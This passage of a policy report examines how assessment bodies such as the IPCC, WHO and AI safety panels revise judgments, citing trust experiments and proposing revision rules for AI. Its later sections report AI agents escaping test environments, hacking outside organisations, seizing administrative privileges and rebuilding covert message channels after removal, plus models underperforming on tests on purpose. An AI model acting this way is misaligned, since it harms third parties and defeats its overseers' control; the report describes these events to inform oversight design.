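Without the forewarning, reading about changes lowered ratings of trustworthiness by 0.37 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread between people's answers). The forewarning eliminated this drop, but it seems to have done harm when the advice had not changed, perhaps because it raised new doubts.

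These averages suggest roughly when a forewarning is worth issuing. It raises ratings of trustworthiness by 0.28 points if the advice changes and lowers them by 0.19 if it does not, so on that measure it helps on average when the chance of a change is above about 40%. For expertise, the gain is 0.18 and the loss 0.29, so the chance must be above about 60%. A standing assessment with hundreds of judgments will almost certainly change some of them, so a general forewarning at the front of a report is probably worthwhile. A forewarning about one well-established judgment might do more harm than good.

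Nobody in the experiment read a neutral version, so the difference in ratings may have arisen because consistency raised them, not because change lowered them. The researchers gave the forewarning themselves, and people might dismiss the same words from a health authority as an excuse. Every change described was toward more precaution. People might be more forgiving when a body starts out cautious and later relaxes its advice, or they might feel they had made sacrifices for nothing.

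Gretton and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Charlie Rafkin and colleagues, who reminded Americans that Donald Trump had played down the virus before acknowledging the danger. Those participants found the government less credible and paid less attention to official projections when estimating how many people would die. But they may have been reacting to Trump, or to the first statements being plainly wrong, rather than to the inconsistency.

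### Admitting uncertainty before the evidence changes

A body can also prepare readers by stating its uncertainty when it first gives a judgment. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, tested this online with 800 people. Everyone read a statement from an invented public health authority that a new vaccine had no apparent link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Some versions expressed no uncertainty, some said the finding was uncertain, and others also gave a reason, such as the small number of people vaccinated so far. Participants then learned that the statement had been wrong.

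In a study led by Charlotte Dries, trust held up better when the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start. Giving a reason for the uncertainty did no harm. Participants were mostly young and educated, and Dries told Undark in *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that the setup was too artificial to show whether openness would have preserved trust during the real pandemic.

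Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020 on models that projected the spread of COVID-19. People gave more support to projections that sounded certain, but reversals in the projections could weaken that support or even reduce trust in science. This helps explain why officials are tempted to leave out uncertainty. A confident forecast gains support immediately, and officials may have moved on before it fails and causes a greater loss.

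They also found that criticism matters more when readers do not expect it from the critic. Support for science fell when people read that some Democratic governors had questioned the models, while the same criticism from Republican governors had little effect. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) reports that a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, cut support for using the models by 13%. Kriner attributes the difference to people already expecting Republicans to be critical. By the same reasoning, the IPCC would lose more support if a government that usually defends it raised doubts than if an old opponent attacked it again.

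Researchers have also registered *How does the communication of scientific uncertainty in times of changing evidence affect people's trust over time?*, an experiment that names a real body. Participants read an invented WHO recommendation to drink only bottled or boiled water during an outbreak. One group also reads that the recommendation may change as scientists learn more. Everyone then learns what happened three months later. This design is closer to a standing assessment's situation than most published experiments are, because people may already have an opinion of the WHO.

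### Numbers or words

Admitting uncertainty slightly reduces trust, by an amount that depends on how an organization expresses it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first, participants read that the United Kingdom had about 1,484,000 unemployed people, or read similar reports on the number of tigers in India or on global warming. Some versions added a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others said only that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

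The table pools the results of the four online experiments, in standard deviations.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range did not measurably reduce trust in the source, while a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in both the number and the people who produced it. A live article on the BBC website gave some readers the unemployment rate as 3.9% and others as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly.

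People's prior attitudes did not alter their reaction to the uncertainty, even on immigration, where Britons disagree strongly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results for COVID-19 figures in a study of 10,519 people. The Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that the participants came from 12 countries.

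Two later reviews found an average effect close to zero. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, so they may not capture how people react to an institution they already like or dislike.

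*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covers 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement among scientists lowered it by 0.12. Both effects are tiny, but the difference suggests that a panel should say what is unknown before describing scientists' disagreements.

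The average may also hide opposite reactions. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people who agree with a finding will trust it less when told it is uncertain, while people who disagree will trust it more. If so, a panel that lowers its confidence could gain trust among its critics and lose it among its supporters.

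Trust should sometimes fall. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people. Labelling evidence as low in quality, or as being of uncertain quality, made people trust it less and use it less in their decisions. The WHO should want this reaction when it rates evidence as low certainty. A body that judged its success only by how much people trusted it would have a reason to omit the label.

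### Scientists who admit error

Experiments about individual scientists had more encouraging results. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers about scientists whose results other teams had tried to repeat. Respondents cared more about how a scientist pursued knowledge and reacted to the new evidence than about whether the original result was true.

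Marlene Altenmüller, Stephan Nuding and Mario Gollwitzer (2021) ran two studies with 702 people in total. Participants saw researchers who criticised their own past work and said they would reform their methods as more trustworthy and credible than those who did not. The second study suggested that much of the difference came from a penalty for showing no self-criticism. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 people in total. Participants found scientists more trustworthy when they thought the scientists knew the limits of their knowledge.

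Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists about a failed attempt to replicate someone's finding. The scientists overestimated how much such a failure would hurt a colleague's reputation, and they thought less badly of a colleague who admitted being wrong than of one who did not.

By contrast, Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich (2020) found that people trusted psychology as a whole less after learning how many of its findings had failed to replicate. They then tried telling people that psychologists had become more transparent, explaining why replications fail, and reporting that replication rates had recovered. None of these clearly restored trust, although the samples were too small to rule out modest benefits.

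### Why individuals gain and institutions lose

The two groups of experiments mostly compare different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiments on error admission, everybody knows that something has gone wrong, and what varies is whether the scientist admits it. Gretton and colleagues compared an authority that had changed its advice with one that had not. A body can lose trust by changing its judgment and still lose less than it would by defending a mistake.

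Suppose, using invented figures, that people rate the solvent panel at 5.2 out of 7 when they know of no mistake, 4.8 after it admits one, and 3.6 after someone else exposes a mistake it has denied. If the panel finds an error that nobody has noticed, admitting it lowers its rating by 0.4 points. Keeping quiet lowers the rating by 1.6 points if somebody finds the error and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If the panel considers only its reputation, it should admit the error when the chance of discovery is above 25%. This would explain why a body may hide small errors and admit conspicuous ones. A public procedure for reporting errors raises the chance of discovery, which makes honesty the better choice for the body as well as for its readers.

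Trust also has several parts. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes how admitting uncertainty can raise perceived integrity, or honesty, while lowering perceived competence, at least for some people. Someone judging a single scientist may care most about honesty, but people who depend on a health agency for instructions also need it to be right, so they may give more weight to competence.

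Politics also makes these experiments different from corrections by the IPCC or the WHO. Most participants have never heard of the scientist, who is often fictional, and have no stake in whether the theory holds up. The IPCC and the WHO have opponents who gain from presenting a correction as proof that the body cannot be trusted, and supporters who may resent having defended the old judgment.

### Which features of a change matter

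Advance notice has the best support, since both Gretton's forewarning and Dries's early admission of uncertainty protected trust. Only the admission of uncertainty helps readers decide how much to rely on a particular piece of advice, because it indicates how firm that advice is, whereas a forewarning is a general notice that any advice may change.

The value of a stated reason is less clear. Gretton's message combined an explanation with advance notice and a request to see things from the authority's side, so the effect of each part is unknown. In Dries's experiment the reason did no harm, and in Wingen's it did not clearly repair trust already lost. An explanation may work better before the change than after it. A body still has grounds to give reasons, because readers need them to judge whether the new verdict is better than the old one.

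Who points out an error also matters. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme (2016) showed people a science blog post about flawed research. When the blogger disclosed the flaw, readers rated the blogger as less expert but more honest and well-meaning than when another scientist pointed it out. Evidence on news stories conflicts. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one study in which readers trusted scientists more when the scientists disclosed uncertainty themselves, and another, by some of the same researchers, in which trust in the medical profession rose when outsiders raised it.

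Nobody seems to have varied the size of a reversal and measured the effect. The nearest evidence is the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, who made the range around an unemployment figure half as wide or twice as wide. The width barely affected how uncertain the number seemed. If people judge changes in the same way, they may react more to a body revising a figure than to whether the figure moved by 2% or 50%. That would be a problem for the ice-sheet experts who make many small corrections, but this is a guess.

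No experiment on a revised AI risk assessment seems to exist either. The different statements about loss of control in February and September 2026 would make a good test case. Researchers could show some readers both statements without comment, and show others both statements with a note on the different definitions and the evidence from Hugging Face.

### How policymakers react to new evidence

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw new results and estimated it again. Policymakers responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

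Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 4 percentage points. A study that finds 6 points will change the official's mind more than one that finds 2. The official will also react to the 6-point finding in much the same way whether its confidence interval runs from 5 to 7 or from −3 to 15. So if the solvent panel lowers its confidence but keeps its judgment, officials may not notice the change.

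The experiment closest to standing assessments took place at the Paris climate summit in 2015. Valentina Bosetti, Elke Weber and colleagues asked about 200 policymakers and negotiators how much the world would warm by 2100, showed them climate models' forecasts in formats like the IPCC's, and asked again. The participants gave the forecasts less weight than their prior beliefs. An official who expected 3°C and saw forecasts centred on 4°C would typically end up below 3.5°C. Participants moved further when they saw the individual models' estimates along with the range. Business students started from similar beliefs and moved closer to the forecasts, whatever the format, so results from students or the public may not carry over to negotiators.

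Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians information about public services and found that their attitudes affected how they read it, and that more evidence made this bias stronger. An update with 30 new studies may thus be less persuasive to a hostile minister than an update with three.

Other officials do act on what they learn. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, telling some mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. In a separate experiment, officials valued studies with larger samples more highly. However, reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors had no earlier policy to defend.

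These experiments measure how officials respond to new evidence, not what they think of a body that revises its judgments. Nobody seems to have published interviews with users of IPCC, WHO or AI reports about whether a revision made them trust the next edition less. Officials could react very differently from the public because they deal with the same body for years, and many have staff who can read the reasons for a change. They may also have defended a law or budget based on the old judgment, and a reversal would then cause them trouble even if they thought it was right.

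### Corrections that do not reach readers

Experimenters show participants the correction or reversal. Outside the laboratory, many people never hear of it, just as 56% of Americans had not heard of the leaked climate emails. A correction that few people see does little damage to trust, but it also leaves people relying on the old error.

The best evidence comes from retracted research. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. Schneider and other colleagues (2020) followed citations to a trial of omega-3 supplements that a journal had retracted in 2008 because its data were false. Of the 112 later citations they could check, 107 did not mention the retraction.

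Publicity does not reliably stop researchers from relying on retracted papers. The retractions of two COVID-19 papers based on Surgisphere's data, including the one that led the WHO to pause its hydroxychloroquine trial, made news around the world. In January 2021 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that, of 200 later papers citing the two studies, more than half used the discredited work as support without noting the retraction.

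New evidence against an unretracted finding spreads even less. Paul von Hippel (2022) studied well-known psychology findings that other teams had failed to replicate. Citations of the originals fell by only 5% to 9% on average, a change that chance could explain, and fewer than 3% of the papers citing an original also cited the replication attempt. An interim update resembles a failed replication because it is a separate document that readers of the original have no particular reason to look for.

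Retractions are an imperfect guide to corrections in assessments. An erratum usually changes one sentence in a report that remains sound, so someone citing the rest of the report need not mention the erratum. Ministries may also have staff who follow a body's announcements more closely than researchers follow journals. Nobody seems to have counted how often people repeat a figure after the IPCC has corrected it.

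A dated list of errata on a website is probably not enough. Someone who downloaded the report last year has no reason to visit the page, and a civil servant who copied a figure into a briefing may not remember its source. A body can reach new readers by putting the correction in the online text and on the download page. To reach existing readers, it has to write to them, as the WHO's handbook tells staff to do when they doubt a recommendation, so it needs to know who uses the report.

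## Revision rules for AI, tested against events of 2025 and 2026

Neither international AI assessment seems to have published rules on when it will change a judgment. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise the work, though, and companies and investigators have disclosed enough information since May 2025 to test some simple rules.

### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report both start from the evidence dilemma, the risk that proof of a danger will arrive too late for governments to act on it.

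In the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, detection took longer than assessment. Models made by Anthropic hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic discovered this only after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced an attack that turned out to come from OpenAI's agents. The UN panel published its brief on that attack on 21 September. The earliest break-ins therefore went unnoticed for about three months. An assessment body then took another two months to weigh what had happened, and assessors can shorten only that second delay.

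The UN panel lists several reasons why good evidence about AI is scarce. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models may also have memorised the answers to a test.

The dilemma is real, but people can misuse it. It predicts a lack of evidence, so someone could cite it to support action against any danger, even an imaginary one. Governments can limit this misuse by matching the step to the evidence. An order to keep records of safety tests costs a developer little, and a government can easily withdraw it. A ban on a type of model costs far more and needs better evidence. Assessors don't choose between these steps, but they can say how likely a danger is and when they expect better evidence.

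### Proposals for organising the work

Drawing on a workshop of AI and international relations experts, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could produce everything governments need. Involving many governments slows the work, and using only peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest evidence, much of which companies hold.

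They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, and governments would help draft it, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of the most advanced systems at least once a year, under a different organisation. The two groups would cooperate, but neither would have to wait for the other.

Governments followed this plan only in part. The yearly report on advanced AI continued, still with British government staff in its secretariat. But the UN also set up a scientist-run panel that reports yearly. Pouget and colleagues had feared that such an arrangement might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. There are now two fast assessments but no slow, government-approved one. The plan also left open what should happen between yearly editions.

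In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford University researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, bringing it together and reaching agreement on what it means. He thinks the International AI Safety Report brings evidence together well, but that nobody has a proper process for reaching agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference, lead such a process, and that it adopt the IPCC's preference for reasoned agreement over votes and its standard terms for uncertainty.

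NeurIPS could draw on far more AI researchers than any panel, and its members already review papers through an online platform. However, AI companies fund much of the conference and employ many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Judgments made at a yearly conference would also go out of date as quickly as those in a yearly edition. Few of the attendees are experts on viruses or employment.

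*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about calculating AI risks. In a simple risk model, someone attacking a hospital's computers might need to find a flaw (a 20% chance), write a program that exploits it (25%) and avoid detection (10%). Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of success. If new tests showed that AI raises the chance of writing the program to 75%, assessors would change that one number, the total would rise to 1.5%, and readers could see what had changed and why.

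The steps may also depend on each other, because an attacker who can write the program may be better at hiding too. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would then understate the danger. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies and let assessors update the estimate as test results and incidents arrive. They also explain that methods from nuclear engineering don't transfer easily, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail, but nobody can do that for a system that people use for almost anything. They call for institutions that can keep risk models up to date.

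Many proposed treaties on AI safety would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed limit goes out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares plans for revising such limits. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be necessary every couple of months.

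### Doubts about the IPCC as a model

Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN aim for something like the IPCC but doubted that it could succeed. They noted that later bodies modelled on the IPCC had not gained the same influence, and that the IPCC had become more politicised. They also considered the UN's committee on atomic radiation, in which scientists write the reports and governments comment without approving them. That arrangement works partly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions, conditions that do not hold for AI.

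The UN panel works more like the radiation committee than the IPCC. A week after it published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether outsiders could trust the result, because the panel had left unclear how it secures its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). This criticism matters more for quick revisions than for full editions, because outsiders can judge a full edition partly by its long review but have less to go on with a brief that experts write in ten weeks.

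The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes a cheaper option, in which national governments collect and analyse most of the data and the UN combines their reports. The WHO monitors epidemic risks this way. This option would suit harms that happen in every country, such as fraud, better than the capabilities of models that a few companies develop.

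### How much evidence each kind of claim needs

AI assessments contain several kinds of claim, so a single evidence threshold would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The thresholds in the table are suggestions that no organization has adopted.

| Claim | Enough evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | One demonstration that outsiders have verified | A developer's description of a test |
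| A trend holds | Several measures by different groups that agree on the direction | One benchmark |
| Harm is occurring | Incidents whose cause investigators have established | A rising number of reports |
| A safeguard works | Repeated attacks by independent testers, plus a record of use | A period without known failures |

One example can prove that a capability exists. In spring 2026 an AI model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending two malformed packets. Anyone with the right skills can check that the flaw is real, so assessors don't need more cases to conclude that AI can find such flaws. But they should not conclude from this example that AI can break into a well-defended company, which is harder.

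Failing a test for a dangerous capability is now much weaker evidence that a model is safe, since a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. His point about passing still holds, because a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

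The UN panel's July report gives a good example of a trend, using two measures of AI progress. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 months around October 2024. Both measures sped up, but by different amounts, so an assessor can be more confident that progress accelerated than about how much. Both also rely on tests with clear answers, so they could be wrong in the same way about work that is harder to score.

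A single benchmark can mislead. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Up to 35% of some models' output matched the test's text word for word, compared with 18% on similar tests, which suggests that those models had seen the problems in training. The update also cites an estimate that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong.

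Incident counts are hard to interpret because people are both using AI more and reporting problems more often. If a database records 40 incidents when 400 million people use AI and 100 when a billion do, the rate has stayed at one per 10 million users. Some harms, such as job losses, may not appear as incidents. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish researchers found almost no effect on jobs or wages. An assessor could say with some confidence that AI may be harming young American workers, but not that it is reducing employment in general.

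A claim that a safeguard works needs the most evidence, because the safeguard has to withstand every attack, not just the ones testers tried. If testers attack a safeguard 300 times and never succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 1% (statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts). At that rate, criminals who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 100 times. They may also use methods that the testers never considered.

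OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows the risk of declaring a problem solved after a short period without failures, since such a judgment made on 5 July would have been wrong within a fortnight. On 4 July a service outage revealed that OpenAI's agents had gained administrative privileges on internal systems. The company withdrew the privileges, patched the system and removed the platform the agents had used to exchange messages. According to the Center for AI Safety, the agents built another message board within days and went on to attack Hugging Face.

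### Should it be easier to raise concern than to lower it?

These thresholds make it easier to report a danger than to report that it has gone. One argument for this is that a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, as it did in the solvent example. Another is that developers control much of the evidence and gain from reassuring results. Miotti and Wasil go further and want developers to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe.

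The main argument against it is that mistaken concerns pile up. If each year assessors wrongly raise a concern about 10% of the harmless risks without one, and lift 30% of the mistaken concerns from earlier years, a quarter of the harmless risks will carry a concern in the long run (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30)). If they lifted 90%, the share would be 10%. A government will find it harder to notice the serious risks on a list full of harmless ones.

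An imbalance also affects how countries see the assessment. The Irish representative on the advisory panel for the interim International AI Safety Report formally objected that its tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. Countries that worry more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers may stop reading a report they think always leans the same way.

Assessors can keep much of the benefit of the lower bar by applying it to warnings but not to estimates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could help someone cause a catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for new kinds. A government can take precautions based on such an estimate even though it doesn't exaggerate the danger. Each warning should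 also lapse on a set date unless assessors renew it with reasons, which would force them to look again at old concerns.

### Three rules and four events

Nobody seems to have compared revision rules for AI assessments, so the test below is original analysis. It applies three rules to an imaginary body that covers all of AI risk.

Under the first rule, the body publishes only a yearly edition, on 3 February, with a cut-off at the end of November, as the second International AI Safety Report did. Under the second rule, it also publishes updates on 3 June and 3 October, each with a cut-off one month before publication. Under the third rule, it publishes the yearly edition and responds to triggers, with a short notice two weeks after each trigger and a full brief after ten weeks. Ten weeks is slightly longer than the UN panel took to respond to the Hugging Face attack.

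The test uses these events:

- On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous capabilities.
- On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance questions*.
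- On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the attack by AI agents.
- On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish the methods.

The table gives the delay in months between the day each event became public and the day the body would publish an assessment of it. The last column shows what the real assessments did.

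| Event | Yearly only | Yearly plus two updates | Yearly plus triggers | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards | 8.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 4.8 (Key Update) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 (UN report) |
| Break-ins by agents | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 (UN brief) |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | 14.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 | None yet |
| Average | 9.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | |

Yearly editions do badly in every case. They do worst on the cryptographic weaknesses, because the companies announced these five days after the cut-off and readers would have to wait until February 2028 for an assessment. A note from the chair, like the one Bengio added about OpenAI's o3, could mention them sooner but would not assess them.

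Two scheduled updates remove most of the delay if the body spaces them evenly, leaving an average of 3.7 months. If it published one in October and the other in November, as the International AI Safety Report did in 2025, the average would be 6.1 months. Triggered briefs have an average delay of 2.3 months, but they are not always faster. Mythos came out just before the June update's cut-off, so the scheduled update would have covered it sooner than a triggered brief.

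Triggers help most by prompting a short notice, because readers would learn within two weeks that a judgment was under review. The notice would have to be modest in its claims. A notice on the Hugging Face attack would have appeared on 30 July, before OpenAI revealed on 5 August that its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and before outside investigators reported on 26 August. A body that published its full assessment in July would have had to revise it twice within a month.

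The first interpretation of an event may also be too narrow. Most coverage of Mythos treated it as a tool that criminals might misuse. Three weeks after the announcement, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should treat it as a question of control. A body that assigned Mythos only to its cybersecurity authors might have missed that question.

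### False alarms

Counting false alarms requires a precise trigger. Suppose the body opens a review whenever a developer restricts a model or a finding because it may be dangerous, or an AI agent interferes with other people's systems without instructions to do so. A false alarm is then a review that leaves the published judgment unchanged.

Between 22 May 2025 and 5 December 2026, this trigger would have gone off at least 13 times. Besides the four events in the test, stricter safeguards on three other models would have set it off in summer 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model might be the first to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute each found that agents had acted against outsiders during tests.

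Some cases were minor. An agent asked to book a gym class hacked into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) described agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's that made 18,000 posts on a German message board to communicate, an incident researchers found less severe than the Hugging Face attack.

The body could reduce the number of reviews by adding each new alarm to any open review of the same question. The 13 alarms would then lead to six reviews.

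| Review opens | Question | Alarms | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Biological misuse | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent | Changed judgment |
| 1 August 2025 | Biological misuse | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-5 | False alarm |
| 7 April 2026 | Hacking ability | Claude Mythos Preview | Changed judgment |
| 16 July 2026 | Agents outside their limits | Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta, AI Security Institute, gym, German message board | Changed judgment |
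| 7 August 2026 | Hacking ability | Astra | False alarm |
| 5 December 2026 | Cryptography | Joint statement | Probably a changed judgment |

Two of the six reviews would have been false alarms, and the one in August 2025 could have been avoided. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think the day after the first review of biological misuse would have ended. An editor could have covered both models by keeping that review open for another week.

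These results make the trigger rule look better than it is. Someone who already knew about the events wrote the trigger, and one written in early 2025 might have covered only biological weapons. The count also excludes attacks directed by people. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that divided a campaign among several AI agents to get around safeguards. If the trigger had covered such attacks, the body would have received many more alarms.

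The trigger would also miss slow changes, such as the acceleration in Epoch AI's index, which no company announced and which emerged from two years of scores. With both triggers and updates, the average delay for the four events would be 2.2 months, hardly better than with triggers alone. The reason to keep the updates is therefore to catch developments that never make the news.

### Keeping track of changes

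Readers need to know which version of a judgment they are using. A simple system would number each judgment, changing the first digit for a full edition, the second for a change of judgment and the third for a correction. The log below is an invented example for a judgment about whether AI agents break their limits.

| Version | Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 February 2026 | Agents sometimes break rules in laboratory tests; medium confidence | Full edition |
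| 2.0 | 3 June 2026 | None | Authors checked new studies and kept the judgment |
| 2.0.1 | 20 June 2026 | Corrected the date of one study | A reader reported the error |
| 2.0.1 | 30 July 2026 | Judgment under review | Hugging Face attack |
| 2.1 | 24 September 2026 | Agents have also broken rules in real systems; high confidence | Brief on the attack |

The June entry is a one-line notice of no change, like the solvent panel's dated paragraph. It would give an official in mid-June a reason to trust a judgment from February. The correction has its own number so that nobody mistakes it for new evidence. Error reports should also go to a separate address, with a published deadline for replies, because an author busy with a brief on the latest incident will tend to put off a complaint about a footnote.

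A log would also help when two assessments disagree. Bengio and colleagues put the best FrontierMath score at about 10% at the start of 2025, while the UN panel put it at 19% that January. The difference probably comes from different sets of problems or different test runs, but an official can't tell. If the log gave each figure's source and date, the official could quickly find out.

The log should also record dissents. The Irish objection concerned the tone of a whole report, so no later evidence could settle it. A dissent is more useful if it names one judgment and the evidence that would change the dissenter's mind. Assessors could then turn that evidence into a trigger. Opponents may quote dissents to discredit the body, and experiments suggest that news of disagreement among scientists lowers their credibility slightly. But when members only have to agree broadly, as on the UN panel,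 readers can't tell whether one person doubts a finding or 15 do.

### Evidence that nobody may publish

Some evidence about AI is too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish. IARC avoids this problem by using only evidence that the public can examine. An AI assessment with that rule could not address the cryptographic weaknesses, because only the companies and some governments know what they are.

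The investigation of the Hugging Face attack offers a better model. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers could see who had investigated, for how long, and whether the missing parts mattered. The investigators also added to OpenAI's account. According to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), Cotra told a reporter that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers they wanted.

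Six days is a short time for an incident in which agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and OpenAI decided who got access. Pouget and colleagues suggested a more permanent arrangement, in which companies would give data to trusted intermediaries, who would remove sensitive details before passing it on. Government institutes could do this, but they may not be free to share what they know. The White House has a framework for testing new models before release but does not plan to publish the details.

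Outsiders can sometimes confirm a secret capability without learning the method. If a company says it can break a cipher, an agency could encrypt a message with a random key and send the company only the scrambled text. If the company returns the original message, the attack works. This test can't confirm a weakness that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical. In that case, an expert has to read the method in confidence.

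Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the weaknesses are new and valid and affect algorithms now in use, according to *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site. An assessor could therefore report high confidence that the weaknesses exist, but low confidence in any estimate of how much harm they could do. The entry should name the agency that confirmed the weaknesses and set a date for reviewing the judgment.

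Assessors should be stricter about secret evidence that a model is safe than about secret evidence that it is powerful. A company can gain from either claim, since reports of a powerful model may attract investors and reports of a safe one may satisfy regulators. But if assessors wrongly believe a secret claim of safety, governments may drop needed protections. Assessors should not lower a published level of concern because of such a claim unless outsiders have confirmed it.

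### Objections to frequent revision

Officials may stop opening updates if most concern subjects outside their work. Six reviews, each with a notice and a brief, would have produced 12 documents in about 18 months, or eight a year, compared with two scheduled updates a year. The body could let readers sign up for particular judgments instead of the whole series. A labour ministry that signed up only for judgments on its own subject would have received none of the 12.

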